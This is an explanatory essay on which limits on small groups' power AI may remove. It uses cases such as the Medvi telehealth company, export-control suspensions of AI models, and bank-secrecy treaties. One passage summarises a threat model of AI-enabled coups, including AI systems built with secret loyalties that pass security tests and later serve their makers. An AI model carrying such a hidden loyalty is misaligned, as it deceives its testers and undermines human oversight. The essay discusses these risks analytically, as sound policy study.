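# Which limits on small-group power will AI remove, and which will last

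## What small groups lack, and what would make each lack temporary

Fewer people are now needed to write software, draft contracts, analyse markets and answer customers because of artificial intelligence (AI). Large firms and government agencies employ much of their staff for such work. If AI comes to do nearly all of it, a handful of people might run projects that now take thousands. Writers on technology and politics disagree about how far this will go and what would still limit small groups.

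The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours. An employer must pay these people and persuade them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, could let a small group do work on this scale without having to pay or persuade so many people. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, places this in a longer history in which deeper understanding of the world leads to technologies that make ordinary individuals and small groups more capable, for good and for ill.

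A small group is up to a few dozen people who start without state office, a large staff or a large fortune. Large-organization power is the ability to carry out projects that now take a large firm or agency, and to keep them going against opposition. A group that opens forty clinics but loses them as soon as a regulator or competitor objects meets only the first condition.

### Bottlenecks and gates

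A bottleneck is a requirement that still stops a project when all its intellectual work is easy to get done. The idea comes from economics, where Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit an economy, however well it does everything else. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates their argument with a laboratory where a scientist must summarize papers and pipette fluids into test tubes before she can write the next paper. If AI takes over the summaries, someone still has to pipette, and the scientist must still wait for approval from an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people.

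A good enough robot would do the pipetting, but the group would still need approval from the board, whose members decide for themselves. The board is a gate, meaning a bottleneck where another party, such as a bank, regulator, platform or customer, decides whether the group may go on.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "the marginal return to intelligence" to mean how much more intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. The term is an analogy with the returns to labour or land. The return is low when something else is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that limit it: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, physical law, and what he calls constraints from humans, such as legal requirements,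 habits and the behaviour of governments. A biologist faces all five, while someone who wants to open a business faces mostly constraints from humans.

### What a clinic chain or a lender still needs

Suppose a dozen people want to run a chain of clinics and another dozen want to lend money. AI writes their software, manuals, forecasts and applications for almost nothing. Both groups still need other things before they have a business, and those needs exist for different reasons.

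| What the need rests on | Clinic chain | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Work that someone must do | Fitting out premises, examining patients, drawing blood, moving supplies | Inspecting property offered as security, recovering goods after a default |
| Proof that others must believe | Clinicians' qualifications, a record of safe treatment, the founders' identities | A record of repaid loans, audited accounts, the identities of founders and borrowers |
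| Permission that others must give | Licences, contracts with insurers, a bank account | A licence where the law requires one, a bank account, access to payment systems |
| Contests in which only relative strength counts | Good sites, scarce doctors, patients with other clinics to choose from | Cheap funds, borrowers who are likely to repay |

Capital belongs in more than one row. To fund a group, an investor must believe its record, choose to invest, and have no better offer from a rival. A group that tries to make the money in financial markets instead must compete with other traders. The clinics need capital to start, but the lender always needs it because money is what it lends.

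Moving the clinics online would reduce spending on premises but do much less to reduce the need for state permission. National Law Review's *Attorneys General of Three States File Two Sweeping Lawsuits* explains that telehealth policy has long treated care as taking place where the patient is. A chain with patients in ten American states must therefore satisfy ten sets of rules. A state may also contest care that another state permits. Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama filed the two lawsuits on 30 September 2026 to challenge the laws by which New York, Massachusetts and California shield providers who send abortion drugs to patients in other states.

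### The durability test

The test of how long a limit will last is whether it would still hold small groups back if machines did the underlying work as well as people do. If it would, the next question is who could lift or tighten it. A limit is transitional when it depends on a temporary technical gap, either because machines cannot yet do the work or because a group can fool or avoid a check for a while. It is durable when it remains after machines can do the work, because it depends on others' choices, scarcity or rivalry.

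Engineers and manufacturers can end the clinics' shortage of staff to draw blood by building a machine that finds a vein as reliably as a good nurse does, though the clinics would still have to pay for it. A health regulator may then have to decide whether the machine may draw blood with no nurse in the room, in which case the group would need permission instead of labour. Nielsen expects something like this in science as a whole. He thinks AI far more capable than people would clear many of today's bottlenecks and that new ones would arise, some of which later systems might clear.

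The lender's record of repaid loans is harder to supply. Machines that prepare flawless accounts do not help much, because every applicant can then present them and investors learn less from them. A three-year record takes three years to build, since borrowers need time in which to default. Amodei makes the same point about biology, where cells and animals run at a fixed speed and an experiment may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can shorten. The group might forge the record, but this would work only until investors or auditors learned to detect it. The need for a record will last, though investors could relax it by accepting a guarantee instead, or tighten it by requiring confirmation from a bank.

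The result is clearest for permission, and the American market for weight-loss drugs offers a recent example. Telehealth companies sell compounded versions of drugs such as Wegovy. Pharmacies mix these copies to order, and they often cost less than the brand. Companies were supposed to offer them broadly only while the branded drugs were in shortage, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the shortage over in 2025. In February 2026 the telehealth company Hims & Hers announced a compounded version of the Wegovy pill at an introductory $49 a month. RecentlyHeard's *Wegovy Maker Challenges Hims, Weight-loss Drug Copycats* (2026) reports that the company dropped the plan within days, after the FDA threatened action, and that Wegovy's maker, Novo Nordisk, sued for patent infringement.

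In that case, better machines would not have changed the outcome, however well they formulated, prescribed and shipped the pill, because a regulator's decision and a patent stood in the way. The FDA could lift or tighten its restriction, and Novo Nordisk, an incumbent (an organization that already holds the licences, capital, customers or offices in question), could license its patent or go on suing. Size didn't protect Hims & Hers either, since it had about 2.5 million subscribers. But the restrictions were far from complete, and the company went on selling its injectable versions, for which it says it tailors treatment to the patient.

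Competition is a different kind of limit, because AI can let a group do much more than before without giving it any advantage over rivals who have the same tools. Suppose that machines judge credit perfectly. Every lender can then buy the same judgement, and a borrower who is certain to repay takes the cheapest offer. A small lender may win this competition, but it cannot end it, and no official can remove it by granting permission. The constraint eases when a rival withdraws or good borrowers become more plentiful, and it tightens whenever a rival improves.

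Amodei thinks that constraints that are hard in the short run may soften as people use AI to find ways around them. He suggests that AI could help improve the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, but somebody with authority would have to agree to either change. He also names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work but have been held back by regulation or misplaced fear. Whether or not the fears were misplaced, nuclear power at least shows that a human constraint can last for decades after the engineering problem is solved.

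### Renting a gate

A group that cannot meet a requirement itself can often pay someone who already meets it. Medvi, a two-person seller of weight-loss drugs, gets its licensed physicians, prescription processing, pharmacy, shipping and regulatory compliance from outside companies, according to Telecare Aware, a telehealth news site. A lender without a licence may be able to offer loans through a bank that has one. This arrangement is quick, and it replaces a requirement that might take years to meet with a running cost. But the provider can cut the group off, and so can anyone who has power over the provider.

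The same holds for AI itself when a group reaches it through a company's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans who had broken no rule. General access to Fable did not return until 1 July.

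Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that in the week before the controls ended, the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The order in which customers regained access partly reflects Anthropic's earlier choice to offer Mythos only to an exclusive group. Even so, a dozen unknown founders would be unlikely to be on such a list.

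A lessor may also cut off access for its own reasons. In August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that many software developers use, after SpaceX acquired the company. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes a shutoff date of 12 November and says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, but its contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of control. OpenAI also decided to withhold future models in the meantime. Cursor got about eleven weeks' warning, the maximum notice under its custom contract, which is more than a very small customer could count on negotiating.

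A group can reduce this dependence by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but it still has to buy or rent the computers to run it on. Other gates, such as medical licensing, have no downloadable equivalent. Renting helps a group a good deal in carrying out a large project, but much less in keeping that project going against opposition, because an opponent need only persuade or compel the lessor to cut the group off.

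### Outsiders and insiders

Much of the writing on AI and the concentration of power concerns people who are already inside a powerful institution. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) has "a small group" in its subtitle, but it considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage a coup. It describes three ways advanced AI could help them. They could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. They could build systems with secret loyalties that pass security tests and later serve their makers. Or they could keep the most capable systems, including those for weapons design and hacking, to themselves.

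Each of these routes requires a position that outsiders do not have. Someone must already command an army to replace it with loyal machines, or help build a widely used model to hide a loyalty in it. 80,000 Hours likewise expects AI to give the most power to those with access to the best systems, and notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. Hacking is the closest to a route for outsiders because it requires no official position, but Forethought's version depends on exclusive access to very strong cyber capabilities.

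AI removes different limits for insiders than for outsiders. A general or a chief executive depends on subordinates who can refuse, and Forethought's central worry is that AI would end that dependence. Twelve people who plan to start a chain of clinics have no subordinates, but regulators, banks, insurers, landlords and patients can refuse them, and the group neither employs these people nor can replace them. Showing that AI frees insiders from needing their staff's consent therefore doesn't show that it frees outsiders from needing the consent of strangers. An outside group that grows rich may later buy or win its way in, so the definition of a small group depends on where its members start.

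There are three competing forecasts for groups that start outside. The first is that AI will remove the constraints, as machines take over the remaining work and small groups find ways around the remaining barriers. The second is that states and incumbents will respond to small groups' new abilities by tightening the checks and permissions those groups depend on. The third is that large organizations will gain as much from AI as small groups do, so small groups will be able to do far more than before without narrowing the gap with their larger rivals.

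## The case that AI will remove the constraints

The best-known version of the first forecast is that one person will be able to build a billion-dollar company without staff. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on when the first such company would appear. He said it "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen". Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, found investors who agreed. James Currier, a partner at the venture capital firm NFX, thought the tools were already good enough and that founders only had to work out how to use them. He and Alex Gurevich of Javelin Venture Partners expected the first such company to sell consumer software, because a founder can build the product once and then concentrate on finding users. Ford, Currier said, needs separate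 operations to buy parts, make cars and sell them.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote the guide for 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could take over many kinds of work at once, whereas earlier machines each took over one, as when mills replaced hand milling and the printing press replaced scribes. This matters to a small group because automating one task saves little if the group must still hire people for all the others. Hadshar also thinks that some actors could become rich enough to influence existing institutions or bypass them. She mostly has AI companies and governments in mind, but she allows that commercial competition might instead keep bringing better models to ordinary customers, which is the outcome a group of unknown founders needs.

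Nielsen focuses more on what one person or a few people can do to the world than on companies, and he worries mainly about harm. In the 1980s and 1990s the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and he thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now. A group that wants only to destroy needs no licence, customers or reputation, so easier access to expertise removes more of its obstacles than it would for a company. His argument is therefore stronger for a single act than for a business that has to keep operating, such as a chain of clinics.

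James Dale Davidson, an investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times, made an earlier, related forecast in *The Sovereign Individual* (1997). They expected computers and encryption to let talented people earn and keep wealth online, where governments would struggle to tax it. Governments would then have to compete for these people much as firms compete for customers. Altman's founder no longer needs employees, whereas the 1997 book describes people who no longer depend on any particular government. A small group that wants the power of a large organization would need much of both kinds of independence.

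### From cheap labour to open gates

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their claims fit together. The argument begins with the observation that people do most of the work at a gate, such as a licensing requirement. A company that wants a licence pays lawyers to read the rules, consultants to write the safety manual and managers to answer the regulator's questions. Officials then read all of this, and applicants wait when there are too few officials. Large organizations have an easier time partly because they can afford a compliance department.

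If AI does the applicant's paperwork for almost nothing, a dozen people can apply in every state at once, answer each query within the hour and appeal every refusal. The regulator may also use AI to shorten its own queue. This argument is convincing where the difficulty of getting approval is mostly paperwork, but weaker where the paperwork only describes what the regulator wants to know, such as whether a clinic's patients get better.

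The forecast then relies on the group buying what it still can't do for itself, or avoiding the need for it. The founders can pay a company that already holds the required licence, choose a product that doesn't need one, or move to a jurisdiction with fewer requirements. Over time they may also use robots for physical work and AI-run trading to raise capital. The money they save on staff helps them pay for what they lack, though a provider can still cut them off.

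### How much staff work agents can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Its later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

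These numbers support the claim that agents are taking over longer pieces of work, but they are weak evidence about whether a group can leave agents unattended. Agents fail half the time on tasks of the lengths reported, and a pharmacy would not keep an employee who failed that often. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so its estimates of the latest progress are uncertain. And a company's work seldom comes as a series of separate tasks with clear goals.

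AI agents have also done a much larger job, porting Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. In July 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, described how agents had ported 535,496 lines of its code in 11 days while one engineer supervised. A team of programmers might have spent many months on this. But the agents had an unusually exact standard to work to, because anyone could run the old and new programs and compare the results. Founders deciding which clinic to open first have no comparable way to check their choice.

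*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on work with no such answer key. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are very few, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the agents failed after finishing the engineering, when someone had to decide whether the work was any good.

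J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, saw a similar difficulty when his business students tried to build startups with AI agents. In *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, Nolan (2026) reports that the agents performed separate tasks well, but no student had the specialist knowledge to judge all their output. Eggers said the students were partly taking its quality "on faith". On the durability test this is a transitional bottleneck, since better systems could supply the missing judgement. Until they do, a group of twelve can check only as much as its members understand. Separately, many agents can also fail when they work together.

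### Companies of one

Counts of people in business alone give the forecast little support. Nolan cites the US Census Bureau's count of 29.8 million firms with no employees and combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion, and more recent estimates suggest that over 41 million Americans now work this way. But the Census figures date from 2022, before most of today's AI tools existed. The firms averaged only about $57,000 in revenue, and most have very little in common with Amazon.

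New companies were also getting smaller long before AI agents appeared. Eggers says companies less than a year old had seven to nine people fifteen or twenty years ago, and three or four a couple of years ago. Nolan attributes this partly to contractors, who let founders buy marketing, legal work and design without hiring employees. Very small companies could already be very valuable. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. The dating site Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder as the only employee, though Confino says it had about 75 employees by the time the founder sold it in 2015.

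Base44, a platform on which people create software by describing it to a chatbot, is a better test of what AI adds. Maor Shlomo had previously built a company of more than 100 people and wanted to see what he could do alone. He built Base44 in four months. His own AI agents sorted user feedback, looked for faults and ran tests, work that would normally occupy a product manager, a quality engineer and a developer. The platform brought in nearly $1.5 million within a month of its launch in February 2025, and the website company Wix bought it that June for $80 million.

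Shlomo still had to set an alarm every two or three hours at night to check that his servers were running. He shut down his customer-support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself. AI had let him do the work of a team, but he eventually sold the company to Wix because he wanted the consumer marketing skills that Wix had spent years developing.

The savings can also be smaller than you would expect from the headcount. According to Nolan, monthly AI bills at lean startups can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, comparable to the salaries they replace. But a founder can cut an AI bill faster than a payroll, and doesn't have to give agents shares in the company.

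### What AI did for Medvi

Medvi, a telehealth company that contracts with outside doctors and pharmacies, is the most striking case so far. Matthew Gallagher opened it in September 2024 after spending $20,000 on software and a first month of marketing, and his only employee is his brother Elliot. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, puts Medvi's 2025 sales at $401 million and its profit at $65 million, and says sales are on course to reach $1.8 billion in 2026. Altman told the Times that he appeared to have won his bet. Medvi hasn't strictly settled the bet, because it has never raised outside money and has no official valuation.

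The New York Times says it checked Medvi's revenue and profit against the company's financial records. In *The back story behind the first “$1.8 Billion” dollar “AI Company”*, Gary Marcus quotes a friend who wonders why the company would be telling the truth about only these figures.

AI did most of the work of setting up Medvi. Gallagher used it to write the code and the website copy, make the advertisements, answer customers and analyse sales. He was ready to open within two months. But his chatbot invented prices, which he honoured, and told people that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it didn't. When customers asked for a person, it transferred them to his mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls.

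As the company grew, Gallagher gave some of this work back to people. He replaced his AI accounting tools with an accounting firm, hired a law firm and media agencies, contracted two engineers, and passed customer calls to his telehealth suppliers. Vasant Dhar, who studies trust in AI systems at New York University, had told Confino in 2024 that founders would not give AI tasks where a mistake could ruin them. Dan Sutera, a startup founder, said in the same article that he would qualify the label "one-person company" if the company relied on contractors.

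### What Medvi rented

Two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provide the parts of the business that require a licence. CareValidate's software connects a seller's customers with doctors who write prescriptions and pharmacies that fill and ship them. A founder with no medical training can therefore pay fees for these services and start a business almost immediately. Medvi spent the most on these fees and on marketing, and less on software.

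PYMNTS's *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here* compares Medvi with Hims & Hers, which had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025. Medvi had about $200 million in sales per employee, against just under $1 million at Hims. The gap is misleading because the doctors and pharmacists who serve Medvi's customers work for other companies. Medvi had a higher profit margin, at 16.2% against 5.5%, but on those figures Hims made about twice as much profit.

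Renting also gives a company little that its rivals can't get. The plaintiff in a lawsuit over pills that a customer bought through Medvi says that OpenLoop was behind at least a dozen nearly identical online shops. A supplier's problems can also affect all of its clients. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reports that a hacker broke into OpenLoop's systems in January 2026 and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients.

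### Invented doctors and the FDA's letter

Medvi could rent medical licences, but it had no track record to show new customers. AI made one easy to imitate. Medvi's first website used before-and-after photographs from around the web with the faces changed, and a ticker of news logos gave the impression that major outlets had written about the company. A doctor listed on the site told Futurism that he had nothing to do with the company.

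On 3 April 2026, Buntz found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi in Meta's ad library, many from doctors who appeared not to exist. One called himself Professor Albust Dongledore. Another, Dr. Robert Whitworth, advertised an erectile dysfunction drug from a Facebook page categorized as an "Entertainment website". Gallagher told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising went through affiliates, outside marketers paid for bringing in customers, and that the company acted against those who used undisclosed fake doctors. After the reporters asked questions, the number of active advertisements fell to about 2,800.

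The FDA had already written to Medvi on 20 February 2026 about a different problem, a website, medvi.io, that advertised compounded versions of weight-loss drugs. The agency said the site falsely suggested that Medvi made the drugs itself and that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. It threatened seizure or an injunction if Medvi didn't correct the violations. FDA's *Join Josie* (2026), a letter of the same date to another company, contains similar complaints, and Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among 29 companies that appear to have received such letters.

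Gallagher replied publicly on 8 April that his company had "never received a letter from the FDA". He said that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate, and that Medvi had made the affiliate remove outdated material from the site. But the FDA had addressed the letter to MEDVi, LLC and used the company's own email address. Futurism also found that Medvi's main site, medvi.org, had shown the same misleading bottles in December 2025, when the FDA carried out its review. It asked whether MEDVi, LLC was Gallagher's company and who the affiliate was, but got no answer.

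### The lawsuits

The suit over the pills concerns tirzepatide, the active ingredient of the injectable drug Zepbound. According to the complaint, published by the law firm Chimicles (2026), the plaintiff used Medvi to buy tirzepatide tablets that no regulator had approved and that the body had no demonstrated way of absorbing. The suit names OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx as defendants, but not Medvi, so in this case the suppliers face the legal risk as well as doing the regulated work.

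Other plaintiffs have sued Medvi directly. One sued in May 2025 under a federal telemarketing law. Nobody appeared in court for the company, and the plaintiff later dropped the case. In March 2026 another filed a class action in California over spam from affiliates, seeking $1,000 for each unlawful email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. At one email each, that would be at least $100 million, which is more than Medvi's total profit since it opened, which Gallagher put at $70 million to $80 million.

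The threat to the product itself may matter more than any of these suits. Now that the shortages are over, many sellers add an ingredient such as vitamin B12 to the drug and argue that the result is no longer a copy. On 1 April 2026 the FDA said such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber records that the change makes a significant difference for the particular patient. In Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*, a lawyer who has defended telehealth companies calls compounding a kind of grey area and says the FDA has historically been reluctant to tell doctors they cannot do it.

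Medvi kept trading through the spring. In April it claimed more than 500,000 patients on its homepage, and on 10 April it took down the profiles of the two doctors shown there. Regulators kept up the pressure on sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs, and in June the FDA (2026) wrote to another of them, Fitish. Large companies have also faced action. The Fashion Law's *As GLP-1s Transform Telehealth, the FTC Takes Aim at Hims* describes a Federal Trade Commission suit accusing Hims & Hers of enrolling customers in subscriptions without their consent and misrepresenting how it handled their health data.

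Someone who holds the first forecast could accept all of this and still count Medvi as a success. Gallagher had made tens of millions of dollars by the time the FDA sent its letter, about 17 months after the company opened. Most of the violations also concerned advertising, and a more careful founder could have rented the services of the same doctors and pharmacies without inventing any doctors. But nobody knows how many of Medvi's customers would have come without the fake doctors and altered photographs. AI and rented licences were enough to build the business if most would have come anyway, but if few would have, its growth depended on a deception that regulators, courts and Meta can make much harder to repeat.

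## The case that states and incumbents will close the gaps

The forecast that states and incumbents will tighten their checks starts from the fact that whoever grants a permission can change its terms once people abuse them. Meta, for example, decides what an advertiser must prove before an advertisement runs, and it can require more proof than it did when Medvi's invented doctors appeared.

Incumbents have reasons to press for such changes. A bank that spends heavily on checking its customers may lose some of them to a lender that doesn't, and Novo Nordisk stood to lose sales to cheap copies of its pill. Such companies already employ lawyers, belong to trade associations and deal with regulators every week. Newcomers often compete with one another and seldom lobby together. After a scandal, an incumbent can also ask for a rule that protects both the public and its own market.

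The forecast can be right even if enforcement is imperfect. One person may hide a bank account for decades, but a lender with a million borrowers has to be easy to find. If states have closed gaps used by people who were hiding, they should find it easier to act against a business that advertises.

### Barlow's declaration and its critics

People predicted that technology would put them beyond the reach of governments long before there were AI agents. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) to protest against a new American law that restricted indecent language online. He told governments that they had no means of enforcement that people online had reason to fear. He argued that states could not impose order on online identities by physical force because those identities have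 no bodies. But he conceded that people would go on consenting to governments' "rule over our bodies".

The concession matters because online businesses have staff, equipment and bank accounts in places that governments control. Goldsmith and Wu (2006), in *Who Controls the Internet?*, describe how governments used this to reassert their authority during the internet's first commercial decade. Their opening case is a lawsuit in a French court to stop auctions of Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo. Gannon's review, *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, explains that Yahoo claimed it could not tell where its visitors were and would therefore have to obey every country's laws at once. During the case, technology appeared that could locate them, and the court ruled against Yahoo. The company had assets in France, so it could not simply ignore the ruling.

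A state doesn't have to reach an offender directly if it can reach a company the offender depends on. The operators of Sealand, a platform in the sea off England, offered to host websites outside any country's jurisdiction. They still needed credit-card companies to take payments, telephone and satellite companies to carry data, and internet providers to deliver it to users. All of these companies had something to lose, and according to Gannon, Sealand needed them to reach nearly all its potential customers. Medvi and Cursor also faced the danger of relying on access that other companies control, but Sealand's founders thought they had escaped it by moving offshore.

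Jon Postel's story is closer to that of a small group with extraordinary power. In the late 1990s Postel, an engineer who helped run the internet's address system, got most of its administrators to take their directions from his server. He held no high office and had no fortune, yet for about a week he controlled something on which a growing part of the world economy depended. He gave up that control after senior White House officials threatened serious legal consequences, against which his technical ability gave him no protection.

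Users found ways around many controls, including China's internet filters. Goldsmith and Wu reply that "Government controls need not be perfect to be effective", because even imperfect censorship puts a democratic movement at a large disadvantage. Gannon objects that they play down the internet's direct effects on politics. The objection is fair, but a group that wants to run a large lender needs ordinary borrowers, and most of them won't learn to evade a filter to get a loan.

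### Institutional limits on AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads only as fast as people and organizations can change. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They say much of the work that AI speeds up was never the bottleneck, because earlier technologies had already made it fast. The remaining work is often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that spreading a technology can require changes to institutions, laws and norms.

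Medicine is one of their examples. Many doctors already use AI to transcribe their notes, and some ask it for a second opinion. But malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from letting it make their decisions. A clinic chain that used software for most of its work would face all three. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) likewise criticize writers who imagine that AI can dissolve any human institution.

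These arguments show why existing limits may last, but that isn't enough to support the forecast. An institution that is too slow to adopt AI may also be too slow to respond to people who misuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. They also oppose some proposed restrictions, such as broad limits on which models companies may release, and prefer to spread defences across society. In a footnote to their newsletter, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI starts to improve itself.

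The older cases of secret bank accounts, anonymous companies and private digital money give a better idea of whether states can close a gap once people have begun to use it.

### Bank secrecy

French banks report their customers' investment income to the French tax authorities, but for most of the twentieth century Swiss banks did not. A French resident could avoid tax by moving money to Switzerland without declaring it. In 1934 Switzerland made it a crime for bankers to reveal clients' secrets, and people exploited the gap for decades before other countries did much about it. *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that owners failed to declare about 90% of offshore wealth before the 2010s. In Scandinavia, the richest 0.01% of households owned about half of all offshore wealth.

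In 2005, the European Union began taxing the interest its residents earned in some tax havens. The tax exempted accounts held through shell companies, which have no real business of their own, and the use of such companies rose. In April 2009, when the financial crisis had left governments short of money, the G20 group of large economies threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange information about taxpayers. All of them agreed within five days, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties. The G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

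Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested that claim with confidential figures on bank deposits in 13 havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of a country and a haven that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not. A treaty reduced the deposits that the country's residents held in the haven by about 11%. Companies with no reason to fear the treaties owned many of these deposits, so the evaders must have reacted more strongly. If evaders owned half the money, as the economists thought likely, their deposits fell by about 22%.

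Most of the money that moved went to other havens. When France signed another treaty, French deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that still had no treaty with France. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. In a secretly taped conversation, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised to share information with France.

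The treaties were also hard to use. A tax office had to name the person it suspected and explain why, and it could not ask for a list of all its residents with accounts. According to Johannesen and Zucman, the United States made 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted that over 19,000 of its American clients had undeclared accounts. Nearly a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which helped them reach 12 without giving up much.

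By then, the United States had begun using a stronger method. Its Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), passed in 2010 and in effect since 2014, requires banks around the world to report accounts held by Americans. A bank that refuses faces a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States, which few international banks can afford. More than 100 other jurisdictions followed with the Common Reporting Standard. Under it, tax authorities have automatically exchanged information about foreigners' accounts since 2017, without first having to suspect a particular taxpayer.

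Automatic exchange of bank information had a much larger effect. Alstadsæter and colleagues estimate that about 27% of offshore financial wealth escaped tax in 2022, down from about 90%. They started from Danish records of households that transferred money to or from their own foreign accounts in two successive years. In about 30% of these cases, the foreign bank had sent no report, though the transfers showed that the account existed. They then assumed that owners evaded tax on 90% of unreported wealth, the same rate as before automatic exchange, which gives 27%. Other assumptions give 15% to 37%, so the fall is more certain than its exact size.

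*Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) found that automatic exchange had closed about 70% of Denmark's gap between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid. People bringing their money home accounted for the largest part of this reduction. Worldwide, however, the amount held offshore has not clearly fallen relative to the economy, which is one reason not to assume that other countries had Denmark's experience. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries may gain less because they are less able to process the reports.

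Much offshore wealth still escapes reporting. The Common Reporting Standard does not cover property, and perhaps a quarter of the financial wealth that left havens because of it went into real estate in England and Wales. The United States sends its own reports under FATCA but has not joined the common system. Some people buy a second citizenship to confuse the reporting, and others set up their own private bank, which then must report them. Parrinello, in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, estimates that the wealth havens report is about 40% below the true amount.

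### Anonymous companies

Someone who wants to hide an asset can put it in a company's name and keep their own name out of the company's records. Firms called corporate service providers will set up such a company for a small fee. Until recently, many jurisdictions also allowed bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so an owner could sell a company by handing over a piece of paper. No one can say when the abuse began, but it became very common. Johannesen and Zucman found that almost a quarter of deposits in havens belonged on paper to residents of other havens, largely because depositors used sham companies.

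The main international response came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. In 2003 it called on countries to make sure authorities could find out who really owned a company, and to have service providers identify their clients. FATF can put a country on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of doing business there, even though its standards are not a treaty.

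The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether providers followed these standards and reported the results in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They and their assistants posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Some of the supposed clients seemed harmless, while others showed signs of corruption or links to terrorist finance. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and in others the client offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned these versions to providers at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

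Of the providers' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Telling providers about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering them extra money made them less likely to. Providers in tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers stopped before forming the companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. But the pattern suggests that compliance depended on pressure. Rich countries had spent years threatening the havens, while American law did not require most providers to identify the owners of the companies they formed.

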